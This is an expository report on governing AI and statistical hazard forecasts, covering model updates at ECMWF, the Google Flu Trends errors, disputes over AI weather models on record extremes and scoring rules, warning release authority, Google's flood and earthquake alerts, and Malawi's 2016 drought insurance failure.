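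Both systems began using AI forecasts, from the AIFS model, on 10 September 2025. EFAS combines several weather forecasts and weights each by its past skill. AIFS replaced a high-resolution physical forecast and temporarily took over its weights, so EFAS was weighting AIFS by the past skill of a different model. Zsoter, Chevallier and colleagues write in *AI takes CEMS flood forecasting into a new era* that the operators planned to compute new weights once they had a long enough series of AIFS forecasts. They also note that AIFS has less of an advantage in extreme rain because its grid is coarser. The old weights may therefore be least suitable in extreme rain, when flood forecasts matter most.

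Eight months later ECMWF replaced that version of AIFS with version 2. Forecasts from the two versions are not strictly one series, so the operators may have to start again. They could instead run version 2 on past dates. The earlier version needed about two and a half minutes for a 10-day forecast on a single processor, and at that speed a year of four forecasts a day would take about two and a half days. But suitable test cases are scarce, because the new analysis exists for only part of the past and the model would appear too skilful on dates that were in its training data.

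Operators can also change who gets a warning without changing the model. In July 2024 ECMWF opened a test version of EFAS 5.2 that revised the criteria for sending notifications. It provided a form for users' comments and planned to launch the version in August. ECMWF said in its release notes that the upgrade had no impact on the modelling results. River flows were indeed unaffected, but the new criteria had to affect notifications, and a user who checked only for changes to the model would have missed this.

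### Google Flu Trends, 2008 to 2015

The operators of EFAS and GloFAS publish their past simulations and model code, so a national agency can recompute its own thresholds. Google Flu Trends did not give public agencies comparable access. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from search queries. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks, while Google could produce an estimate within about a day. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that matched best.

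Google's flu model underestimated the pandemic that began out of season in the spring of 2009. Google released a revised model that September, fitted to data that included the start of the pandemic. In the winter of 2012–13, Google's estimate at the peak was about twice the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011.

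Heavy news coverage probably led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues also suspected that Google's own changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had altered what people looked up. If so, one part of the company was changing the search behavior that another part's model needed to stay the same. Google revised the model again in 2013, to reduce the effect of sudden news coverage, and in 2014, to include CDC data. It closed the public service in August 2015 and offered its data to the CDC and academic groups.

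The CDC was well placed to notice the errors because it held the figures needed to check Google's estimates. But it could not refit the model, because Google held the search records and had never published the full list of search terms. An outside agency could only correct the finished estimates, though this was still useful. Lazer and colleagues got better results by combining Google's estimates with the CDC's delayed figures than by using either source alone. A weather service can correct a closed model in the same way, by comparing the model's output with local gauges, but the correction may become wrong as soon as the developer releases a new version.

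Since then, developers of AI weather models have become much more open. ECMWF publishes AIFS along with the software for training it, and the companies behind the four outside models released theirs too. ECMWF could therefore run GraphCast for years, and test how an upgrade would affect it, without Google's involvement. A skilled national service could also fine-tune such a model. For the first operational AIFS, fine-tuning took about 3% as many training steps as the main training, although each step was longer.

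Even when a model is open, a weather service still needs the staff and the motive to do this. ECMWF has more data and expertise than almost any other weather centre, but it chose to retire GraphCast instead of adapting it. It could do so because it had a model of its own. A small service with no alternative would have to find the expertise or accept worse forecasts. A service that receives only a company's finished forecasts is still in the CDC's position.

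### What an update procedure must name

A procedure needs to specify what starts a review. A calendar date is the simplest trigger, but USGS's timetable would not have replaced the model in Puerto Rico. A statistical trigger can help, such as requiring analysts to review the model whenever two weekly counts in a row fall outside the forecast's 95% range. If the forecasts are well calibrated and the weeks are independent, this rule will cause a needless review in about one sequence out of nine over a year, which is acceptable. Any change to an upstream model or instrument should also start a review, if possible before the change takes effect. ECMWF did this for Cycle 50r1, and a similar test might have caught the false rain in 2025.

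The procedure must also define who may change what. In the USGS system, software may change the productivity, and analysts may change the rate of decay or the model itself. The newest tools let an analyst adjust parameters and send out the forecast from the same program. This is useful in an emergency, but it means the procedure should specify which changes need a second person's agreement. A flood system should have separate rules for the hydrological model, the weights given to the weather forecasts, the thresholds and the notification criteria, because changing any of them can alter the warnings.

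The service uses the fallback version if an update goes wrong. When USGS automated its aftershock forecasts, it planned for a second server to take over if the main one failed, as Barall, Michael and Hardebeck (2019) describe in *The USGS Automatic Aftershock Forecasting System*. This protects against a breakdown but not against a bad model, because both servers run the same model. An earlier version is a better safeguard only if its inputs still exist. AIFS 1.1 is a poor fallback for version 2 because it performs worse on the new analysis, so a physical forecast may be safer. A flood service that returns to an old model must also restore that model's thresholds.

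A change log should show users which results they can compare. EODC, an Austrian data centre, publishes one for Copernicus's satellite flood maps. When the first part of the version number changes, users cannot combine the new maps with older ones. Smaller version changes keep the maps compatible. USGS lists the model and parameter values with each aftershock forecast, and ECMWF puts a version number in its AIFS files. For a flood warning, the log would have to record the versions of the weather model, the hydrological model and the threshold together, with the date of each change and the name of whoever approved it. A forecaster who sees warnings double in a month could then check for a software update before looking for a change in the river.

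## Who tests an updated model, and against what

Before a service adopts an updated model, someone has to show that it is better than the old one. The result of the test depends on which events the tester counts, which score they use and which dataset they treat as the truth. In 2026, research groups disagreed about whether AI weather models can forecast heat, cold and wind more extreme than any in the historical record. The dispute matters for warnings because a warming climate keeps breaking heat records.

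### The case against AI on records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. It counted a value in the test years, 2018 and 2020, as a record if it was above the highest or below the lowest value in the ERA5 reanalysis for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. A mild day in January can therefore set a heat record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for thousands of the heat records because it covers many cells.

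The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but HRES was better on the records alone at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecasts have an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data. A physical model has no such cap because its equations also apply to temperatures never recorded before.

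Sebastian Engelke and his co-authors concluded that AI models need more testing before early warning systems can rely on them alone. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Why a forecast of the average looks too mild

The three AI models are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time. Developers usually train such models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of all possible outcomes.

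Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C. The best single forecast is 40. If the record is 41 and a tester keeps only the days that broke it, the remaining outcomes are 42 and 44, which average 43, so the forecast looks 3 degrees too low. If the tester keeps only outcomes above 43, it looks 4 degrees too low. The forecast's apparent error grows with the margin by which the selected days broke the record, even though no other single forecast would be better.

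Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove this in general. If Z is the outcome, μ is its average given everything the forecaster knew, and u is the threshold for selecting events, then

E[μ − Z | Z > u] < 0

as long as outcomes on both sides of u are possible. Underestimation that grows with the margin is therefore not proof of a cap.

But this argument does not explain why HRES did better. A physical forecast describes one possible future. If that future were picked at random from the same five temperatures, the forecast would also average 40 and look 3 degrees too low on record days. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as a tendency to forecast more heat, a closer match to the data used to score it, or a real ability to forecast records.

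### Misses, false alarms and the choice of score

Zhang then joined a second study, which compared several scores. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested HRES and three AI models on the records set in 2022. The table converts the study's published rates into numbers per 100 records set.

| Model | Heat records forecast | Of which correct | Wind records forecast | Of which correct |
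|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 | 38 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 15 | 10 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 4 |

HRES caught the most records but also gave far more false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record occurred, which excluded false alarms, HRES generally did best. When they used a weighted squared error that covers hits, misses and false alarms, the AI models did better at longer lead times. That score favours forecasts that are cautious about predicting records, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

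Neither score measures how much an error harms the people who receive the warning. On the heat figures in the table, HRES is a better choice than Aurora if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of costs and losses with a similar result for HRES and AIFS. HRES was worth more where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, and AIFS was worth more where protection was expensive.

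The agency can also change the threshold. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models were about equally good at distinguishing likely record days from unlikely ones, though Pangu-Weather was somewhat weaker. Most of the difference among the models was due to miscalibration. An agency that uses Aurora could catch more records by issuing its warning at a slightly lower forecast temperature, but it would also raise more false alarms.

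An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), recalibrated every model the same way before scoring it. After recalibration, the AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES did. But the study fitted the correction to the same data it used for scoring, so an agency should expect a smaller gain on future events.

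### How to score a probability

An ensemble avoids part of this problem because it gives a range of outcomes and therefore a probability for each. The Brier score measures how good such a probability is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability of the event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose five ensemble members forecast 37, 38, 39, 41 and 43°C, and the record is 40°C. Two of the five exceed it, so p is 0.4. The score is 0.36 if the record is broken and 0.16 if it is not. If records are broken on 40% of such days, the average score is 0.24. A forecaster who exaggerates and always says 80% gets a better score on record days, 0.04, but scores 0.64 on the others, for a worse average of 0.40. The exaggerated forecast therefore looks better than the honest one if the tester counts only record days, a problem statisticians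 call the forecaster's dilemma. A score is proper if forecasters get the best average by giving their honest probability.

The Brier score ignores how far the temperature passes the record. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (twCRPS) includes this:

twCRPS = ∫ from t to ∞ of [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, x is the observed temperature and t is the threshold. The term 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 when x is no higher than z, and otherwise 0. If t is 40 and the observed temperature is 42, the five members give these contributions:

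- From 40 to 41°C, F is 0.6 and the observation term is 0, which adds 0.36.
- From 41 to 42°C, F is 0.8 and the observation term is still 0, which adds 0.64.
- From 42 to 43°C, F is 0.8 and the observation term is 1, which adds 0.04.

The total is 1.04°C. If the temperature had stayed at or below 40°C, the score would have been 0.24, a small penalty for assigning probability to a record that did not occur.

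### Two replies that tested ensembles

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that Zhang and colleagues compared two different kinds of forecast, an average and a single possible future. Wessel's team tested two AI ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physical ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

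Depending on lead time, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble forecast. The figure was 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physical ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of the physical ensemble had forecast even 12 hours ahead.

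Weather services rarely issue a raw ensemble, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected version. For each grid cell and lead time, they fitted

new mean = a + b × (ensemble mean) + seasonal term

new variance = γ + δ × (ensemble variance)

to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, then applied the result to 2022. This is recalibration, since the physical model itself stayed the same. It cut the share of records above every member to 9–16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2. But the corrected ensemble now forecast nearly 40% more records than occurred, and its Brier score was only 14% better than that of the raw one. The AI ensembles kept an advantage, although much of the striking difference in misses came from comparing them with a physical ensemble that nobody had corrected.

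Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles for 2022, up to ten days ahead and on a coarser grid. They measured how far each new record passed the old one:

depth = (new value − old record) ÷ s

where s is the usual year-to-year variation in that month's highest value. If the old record is 40°C and s is 1.5°C, a temperature of 43°C has a depth of 2.

For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' twCRPS was 18 to 34% better than the physical ensemble's with the threshold at the old record, and 55 to 62% better with it at a depth of 2. The advantage was weaker for wind. Three of the four AI ensembles were better than the physical ensemble with the threshold at the old record, but only one still was at ten days and a depth of 2. GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was worse than the physical ensemble for wind throughout.

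The AI ensembles' growing advantage for heat came mainly from raising fewer false alarms, which is valuable but is not evidence that a model will forecast the next unprecedented heatwave. Two days ahead, the physical ensemble gave records that reached a depth of 2 about eight times too much probability. Only 28 cases in the test reached that depth, and several may belong to the same heatwave. On those cases, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physical ensemble. For cold, the AI ensembles scored better than the physical ensemble on the deep records that occurred.

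### When the reference decides the winner

A tester also has to choose what counts as the observed weather. The usual choices are ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, both gridded estimates. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis. Only 317,268 records appeared in both.

Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored the deterministic forecasts for 2020, changing only the reference. For heat records selected with ERA5 and forecast two days ahead, HRES had a typical error of 2.27°C against ERA5 but 0.87°C against the operational analysis. GraphCast's error was about 1.4°C against either, so it was more accurate than HRES when scored against ERA5 and less accurate when scored against the operational analysis. For wind records that occurred, HRES had the smaller error whichever reference they used, so this part of Zhang and colleagues'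 finding is more robust.

The AI ensembles' results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI ensembles clearly outperformed the physical ensemble against the operational analysis, on which developers had fine-tuned both AI models. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Van Velthoven and colleagues found an AI advantage against ERA5, which they also used to define records. Part of that advantage may arise because the physical ensemble's climate differs slightly from ERA5's.

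Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both gridded datasets use their readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen again did better than the physical ensemble, but 50 to 52% of station records were still above the forecasts of every AI ensemble member, compared with 62 to 63% for the physical ensemble. Some of these misses probably occur because a grid cell averages over an area while a thermometer measures one spot. They still matter because people experience the heat at that spot.

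### Heat and wind, but not rain

Both replies are based on a single year, 2022. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, and Van Velthoven and colleagues tested only temperature and wind. Zhang and colleagues left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data has large regional errors. The dispute therefore provides little evidence about floods and landslides.

Evidence on heavy rain is thinner and less favourable to AI. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and found mixed results for extreme rain. In Bangladesh, for example, GraphCast had the smallest average error for rainfall one to three days ahead, but it gave more false alarms for extreme rain than two physical models and scored worse on a combined measure of hits, misses and false alarms. Average error can mislead because a sharp forecast that puts a cloudburst in the wrong valley counts as wrong in both valleys, while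 a forecast of moderate rain everywhere may score better even though nobody can base an evacuation on it.

The review also concluded that physical models keep their advantage on records. But it excluded preprints, so its formal count did not cover the two October replies.

Even for heat, the tests may not show how a model performs on weather unlike any in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the developers used data through 2021 to train the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts. Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years up to 2017. If they used the same version, some of their records may be no hotter than days in its training data. A local record can also resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data.

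Good AI ensembles can beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on record heat, at least in 2022. But a deterministic AI forecast is a poor basis for warnings of record heat or wind unless someone first corrects its tendency to forecast too few records. These conclusions are narrower than either side's headline claim, but they are what the evidence supports.

### Developers, agencies and outside reviewers

Developers usually publish the first test of a new model. They know the model best, but they also choose what to report. Google's researchers reported that GraphCast beat ECMWF's HRES forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and that GenCast, an ensemble model, beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320. Most of these measures average over the whole globe and all days, so they contain little information about rare events.

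Outside researchers can choose harder tests if they have access to the forecasts. Zhang told Physics World that some of the newest models from large technology companies are not publicly available. Van Velthoven and colleagues had to choose their models partly based on whether the forecasts or code were public. A developer can prevent an independent test by keeping both its forecasts and its code private.

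The agency that issues the warning needs a third kind of test, which covers every step from the model's output to the warning. Wessel and colleagues point out that a raw model is only one part of a service's forecast. The service also corrects the output, blends it with output from other models and lets forecasters adjust it, so an update that improves the raw model can still make the warnings worse.

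WMO considers rigorous verification essential before any AI product enters operational use. Its expert groups are developing common tests for physical, AI and hybrid models through the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project. A separate WMO pilot compares AI nowcasts, and ECMWF's AI Weather Quest compares AI forecasts for several weeks ahead. Shared tests make it harder for developers to choose a measure that makes their model look good, but each country still has to decide whether a model is good enough for its own warnings.

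In Malawi's pilot, the user agency tests the Norwegian model Bris by having local forecasters compare it with their existing forecasts. Published results for Bris come from a very different climate. Messori and colleagues report that Bris forecast strong winds over Norway better than ECMWF's physical model, but forecast the strongest winds worse than a regional physical model. In a separate study of Storm Poly, Bris missed the most violent winds near the storm's centre. According to WMO, what it takes to move a model from one region to another is still an open question for pilots like Malawi's.

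A small service will also struggle to collect enough cases. Suppose one model catches 80% of dangerous storms and another catches 60%. If their successes are independent, the worse model has about a 22% chance of catching at least as many of ten storms as the better one. Malawi's forecasters can find gross errors within a season, but they may need many years, or pooled results from neighbouring countries, to rank two decent models on severe storms.

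### Peer review in humanitarian work

Aid agencies face a similar problem when a model's output releases money or supplies before a disaster. The United Nations humanitarian office, OCHA, runs the Centre for Humanitarian Data in The Hague, which introduced a peer review framework for predictive models in 2020. In outline, the review has four parts:

1. The developer documents the model, including its purpose, data, method and known weaknesses.
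2. Technical reviewers who did not build the model examine how well it works.
3. An ethical review considers who could be harmed by its use or its errors.
4. A review of its practical use considers whether an aid agency can act on the output.

For a flood model, technical reviewers might ask whether the developer tested it on floods outside the training data. Reviewers checking ethics might ask which villages the model misses because they have no river gauge. Those checking practicality might find that a forecast two days ahead is accurate but useless, because the agency needs five days to deliver supplies.

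A review covers more than a forecast score does, and someone other than the developer makes the judgement. But it covers only the version the reviewers saw, so after each update the agency has to decide whether the review still applies.

### Performance after the next shift

All these tests use events that have already happened, so none can show how a model will perform after the next baseline shift. Tests on record heat come closest, because the temperatures lie outside the local historical range. But the physics of the atmosphere stays the same in a heatwave, so a model can pass every test on record temperatures and still fail on a newly cracked slope.

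Testers can use past data to simulate a change in a hazard. Wessel and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast them. A landslide service could fit its threshold only to data from before a past earthquake, then test it on the storms that followed. This would show how quickly performance fell and which correction would have helped, but the next earthquake may weaken different slopes in a different way.

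Testing therefore has to continue after release. Before it adopts an update, the issuing authority can name the person who will score its warnings, the score and reference they will use, and the result that would make it withdraw the model. If it waits until after a disaster to choose the score, the developer and the critics can each pick one that supports their side.

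## Who releases warnings and the products derived from them

Even a well-tested model sometimes produces a forecast that looks wrong, such as a flood warning for a river where hardly any rain has fallen. Whether the public sees that forecast depends on who controls its release, which may be an official, a pair of agencies, software or a private company. The same is true of derived risk products, which are computed from the forecast for users, such as an insurance payout.

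### Four ways to release a warning

In many services, an official forecaster approves each warning. For England and Wales, the Flood Forecasting Centre issues a five-day forecast of flood risk every day by 11 a.m., and again whenever its assessment changes. According to the government's guide to the *Flood Guidance Statement*, the centre produces this forecast with the Met Office and local flood teams but issues it itself. A forecaster in this position who doubts a model's output can ask a local team about the river, change the stated risk or wait for the next model run, though waiting too long is dangerous if the output is right.

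Two bodies can also release a warning jointly, as Japan's prefectures and its weather agency do for landslides. Each can catch the other's mistakes, but either can delay a warning. Suppose each body, judging independently, would wrongly reject 5% of the warnings people need and wrongly approve 20% of the false ones. If both must agree, 4% of the false warnings go out, but residents miss almost 10% of the warnings they need. If either body may act alone, residents miss 0.25% of the needed warnings, but 36% of the false ones go out. The bodies therefore have to decide in advance what happens when they disagree.

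Some systems release outputs automatically while a person monitors them, as with the USGS aftershock forecasts. A doubtful output then reaches the public before anyone corrects or withdraws it. This is reasonable if a wrong forecast does little harm before someone notices it, or if the hazard would arrive before anyone could approve the warning.

A private company decides by its own rules whether to show a doubtful output, hide it or attach a disclaimer. The national service cannot withdraw the output and may learn of it at the same time as the public.

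### The case for one official voice

People who receive two conflicting warnings may wait to see which is right and lose time they could have used to leave. Officials also need to work from the same forecast when they open shelters and close roads for an evacuation. For these practical reasons, WMO insists on a single official voice. In WMO's *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems* (2026), Véronique Bouchet, one of its senior directors, repeats that national services must remain the authoritative source of warnings, but adds that wider use of AI will depend on closer cooperation with private partners.

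Governments have taken a similar position on Google's flood forecasts. New Zealand's emergency management agency told the NZ Herald that it would not comment on the merits of any private supplier. It directed the public to MetService for severe weather warnings and to local civil defence groups for flood warnings, so in practice there is one official voice for each hazard. In the European Union, member states are responsible for issuing early warnings, though an EU source quoted in Water News Europe's *European Commission liaises with Google on flood warning systems* said the private sector had "an increasing role to play".

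The policy delays warnings wherever a person must approve them. It also leaves people without any warning where the official service has no gauges, model or night staff. Google Research's *Flood Forecasting* reports that the company's flood forecasts reach 2 billion people in more than 150 countries, and few national services could have built a comparable system. That reach doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, but a village with no official forecast may have no alternative to Google's.

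Issuing warnings through a single voice can also hide an outdated threshold. If a river has changed but the official flood model has not been updated, and no other forecast exists, forecasters have no sign of the problem until the river floods. A rival forecast that differs from the official one gives them a reason to check the model. The public doesn't need to see the rival forecast, so a service can compare several models internally and still issue warnings through a single voice.

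### How Google sets its flood alerts

Google began by passing on official information. In 2016 it started showing alerts and river levels from India's Central Water Commission for more than 170 areas, according to 9to5Google's *Google adds real-time flood alerts to web services in India* (2016). England's Environment Agency joined in 2019. It supplies its warnings in the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for giving a warning's location, message and duration, according to Defra's *First authority in UK to partner with Google public flood alerts* (2019). In such cases, Google distributes the information and the agency remains responsible for its content.

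Google now also makes its own forecasts. One AI model predicts a river's flow or level, and another maps the land the water may cover. According to Google's *SOS Alerts FAQs*, the company shows an alert when a river is above a warning level or when it expects the river to rise above one.

In India, Bangladesh and Brazil, the official agency sets the warning and danger levels, as Google Research's *Access Flood Virtual Gauges* explains. Everywhere else, Google uses the flood expected once every two years as its "warning level", the five-year flood as its "danger level" and the 20-year flood as its "extreme level".

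A return period describes how rare a flood is, not what it damages. Suppose a town's embankment holds back every flood up to the 10-year level, and the national service warns only above that. The river will pass Google's danger level in about 20% of years and the town's level in about 10%. In about half of the years in which Google shows "danger", the official service will therefore correctly issue no warning. A settlement on low ground has the opposite problem, because its houses may flood before the river reaches even the two-year level.

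Google handles doubtful forecasts partly by labelling them. A gauge is "verified" if Google could compare its model with past river flow or satellite images there and the model scored well. "Virtual" gauges include both places where nobody had the data to test the model and places where the model was tested but did not score well enough. A forecaster cannot tell from the label alone which reason applies. Google advises users not to rely on virtual gauges as their only source. It sends phone notifications only for forecasts that meet a higher confidence threshold than the one for display, and it sets the notification threshold itself.

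Google's newer model for urban flash floods gives one probability of a flash flood in the next 24 hours for each 20-by-20-kilometre square, according to *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*. That is too coarse for a city official to know which underpass to close. Because no good historical record of flash floods existed to train the model on, Google used its Gemini language model to extract 2.6 million records from 20 years of news reports. Places with few journalists probably have fewer recorded floods, which could make them look safer than they are.

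### When Google and the national service disagree

Of the four national services in WMO's pilot study with Google, the Czech service made the most progress. Nearing and Cohen (2026), in *The next chapter in flood resilience*, report that the service tested Google's model and found it performed about as well as traditional models calibrated to local rivers. The service also wrote software that connects the model to Delft-FEWS, a widely used program for running flood forecasts. Nearing and Cohen work for Google. The Czech Republic also has good river data, so the result does not show how the model performs where data are scarce.

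In June 2026 Google released the model's design and training software, so a national service can now retrain the model on its own gauges without giving the data away. This is a large improvement on Google Flu Trends, which health officials could never refit. But retraining a local copy does not change the forecasts on Flood Hub, Google's public flood map. A service that corrects its copy for a changed river may therefore forecast a flood when Flood Hub does not.

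Google says it works with the responsible agencies to coordinate its alerts with theirs. Its help page gives no procedure for when Google's model predicts a flood and the agency does not. Google Research's *Flood Hub* has a notice advising users to check official sources, which leaves residents to decide which forecast to trust.

DisasterAWARE, a platform for emergency managers, displays a national agency's flood severity level wherever one is available and never overrides it. Elsewhere it uses a NASA product that combines several models. Users therefore see one assessment for each place, but if the national agency misses a flood, the platform repeats the mistake even when its own models show the danger.

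An independent record of past accuracy would help the two sides resolve such cases. In early 2025, WMO's *Global Flood Pilot* noted that no real standardised process tracked the quality of global flood forecasts. WMO's agenda for a planning meeting that February included Google's pilot in a discussion of how countries fit such products to the single-voice principle. The resulting study is meant to suggest common formats and verification methods, and WMO scheduled its results for the infrastructure commission's 2026 session. Until such methods are in use, a forecaster who thinks Google is wrong about a river can cite only local experience and the service's own records.

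### Earthquake alerts with no time for approval

Strong earthquake shaking spreads at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. If a person took ten seconds to approve an alert, the shaking would travel another 35 kilometres, and the people it reached would get no warning. Earthquake systems therefore send alerts automatically, and a person can only cancel one afterwards.

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts use the motion sensors in phones. When many phones in one area shake together, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude and alert phones further away. By the end of 2023, the system covered 98 countries. According to Google Research's *Android Earthquake Alerts*, the number of people with access to any earthquake early warning rose from about 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion, largely because of Android. Magnitude is one of the hardest things to estimate in real time,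 according to the same account.

That estimate failed in Turkey on 6 February 2023. The first earthquake that day had a magnitude of 7.8, but the system estimated 4.5 about seven seconds after it began and never went above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. Each whole-number increase in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released more than 20,000 times the energy of a magnitude 4.9.

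The estimated magnitude determines who gets an alert and how loud it is. A "TakeAction" alert is for strong shaking and gives people up to 35 seconds to find safety. A "BeAware" alert is for light shaking and does not interrupt the user, so it is nearly useless to someone asleep, and this earthquake struck before dawn. According to TechSpot's *Google admits Android alert failure during 2023 Turkey earthquake*, about 10 million people lived close enough to have received the stronger alert. Eastern Eye reports that 469 people received it. Half a million phones within 64 kilometres received the weaker one. For the magnitude 7.5 earthquake later that day, the estimate reached 6.3, closer but still far too low. Ahmed (2025) reports in *Google alerts offer quick, cheap earthquake warnings* that some of the day's alerts arrived after the shaking had begun.

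Google's own staff later diagnosed the failure and updated the system, and its researchers published their analysis in *Science* in 2025, more than two years after the earthquake. The delay frustrated Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines, who pointed out to the BBC that people had died, according to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*. A journal's referees can question such an analysis, but they do not approve the software, which may have been in use for years by the time they see the paper. During those two years, Turkish officials lacked the most important evidence for judging how far to trust the alerts.

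Mousavi (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, studied the 2025 Marmara Ereğlisi earthquake in north-western Turkey and found that people who got timely alerts were more engaged, found the alerts more useful and trusted future alerts more. That earthquake was far smaller than the one in 2023, so the study could not show whether the system would now recognise another magnitude 7.8 earthquake.

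The opposite error occurred in the United States on 4 December 2025, when the public ShakeAlert system, which USGS operates, sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People hundreds of miles away received instructions on their phones to drop and hold on. USGS quickly cancelled the alert. Robert de Groot, who leads the ShakeAlert operations team, told KQED that it was the first completely false alert the system had delivered.

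USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers. Three sent false readings because of a shared communications fault, a fourth had broken down, and a fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against false signals were not enough. Because three of the stations shared a fault, their combined readings were little more evidence of an earthquake than one station's. Waiting for more stations would reduce this risk but delay every real alert. USGS says it is changing how the software recognises false signals while keeping the alerts fast.

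USGS published this explanation 40 days after the error. California lawmakers were demanding answers within about a week of the alert (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). The different delays are not only due to public and private ownership, since a false alarm on thousands of phones is much easier to notice than an alert that never arrives. But lawmakers can demand an explanation from a public agency, and people in Turkey had no comparable power to demand one from Google.

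### The wrong maize in Malawi's drought insurance

*Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments*, by Diaz and Royz, describes how aid groups have used Google's flood forecasts to trigger cash payments in Nigeria and Bangladesh. When a forecast triggers payments, an error in any later step of the calculation can do as much harm as an error in the forecast itself, as Malawi's government found in 2016.

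African Risk Capacity (ARC) insures African governments against drought. Its software, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how well a chosen crop has grown and then how many people the drought will affect. If that number passes the level set in the policy, ARC pays. The payout is meant to reach the government soon after a failed season, before hunger peaks. Malawi paid about $5 million for coverage in the 2015–16 season, according to ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience*.

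The rains failed, and Malawi's government declared a national emergency in April 2016. The country's vulnerability committee estimated that 6.5 million people would be short of food. The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout* reports that the estimate from the Africa RiskView software was about 20,000. The insurance policy depended only on the software's figure, so ARC decided that no payout was due.

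The software wrongly assumed that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, when many had switched in recent years to a 90-day variety. The difference matters because maize needs water most at particular stages of growth. If planted on 1 December, the 90-day variety matures around the start of March and a 130-day variety about 10 April. Good rain in March after a dry mid-season can therefore still help the slower crop, but it comes too late for the faster one. According to African Risk Capacity, the rainfall that year was particularly bad for the faster maize.

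ARC and the government had both accepted the old assumption. ARC said it had worked closely with technical experts in Malawi to adapt the model, and the government had bought insurance based on the slower maize, as VOA reported. The experts' choice of maize may have been right at the time, but farmers then changed what they planted, and nobody was responsible for checking the crop again before each policy began. In the terms used for warnings, this was a baseline shift in what the drought could harm.

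ARC reopened the case itself after a public outcry. According to the insurance news site Artemis, it examined the fields with a Malawian university, LUANAR, and found the faster maize. When ARC changed only the crop in the software, the estimate came much closer to conditions on the ground and triggered a payout under a revised policy. ARC announced this on 14 November 2016, about seven months after the national emergency. The payout was 6 billion kwacha (about $8 million), or a little over a dollar for each person the committee had counted.

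ActionAid, a development charity, blamed "major defects in the model, data and process" and called the insurance a failed experiment. ARC rejected the criticism and concluded that the case had confirmed its software was robust. The software did produce a reasonable result once it had the correct crop. But the crop setting was part of the product ARC sold, and a calculation based on maize that farmers had not planted was no use to a government during a drought.

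Correcting the policy after the drought was fair to Malawi, but it is a poor general method. The insured government has a much stronger reason to look for errors when a payout fails to come than when an error produces one, and the insurer decides whether to reopen a case in which it may have to pay. If the faster-maturing maize fails more often, the premium should also have been higher from the start. Surveying farmers before the policy began to find out what they had planted would have avoided these problems.

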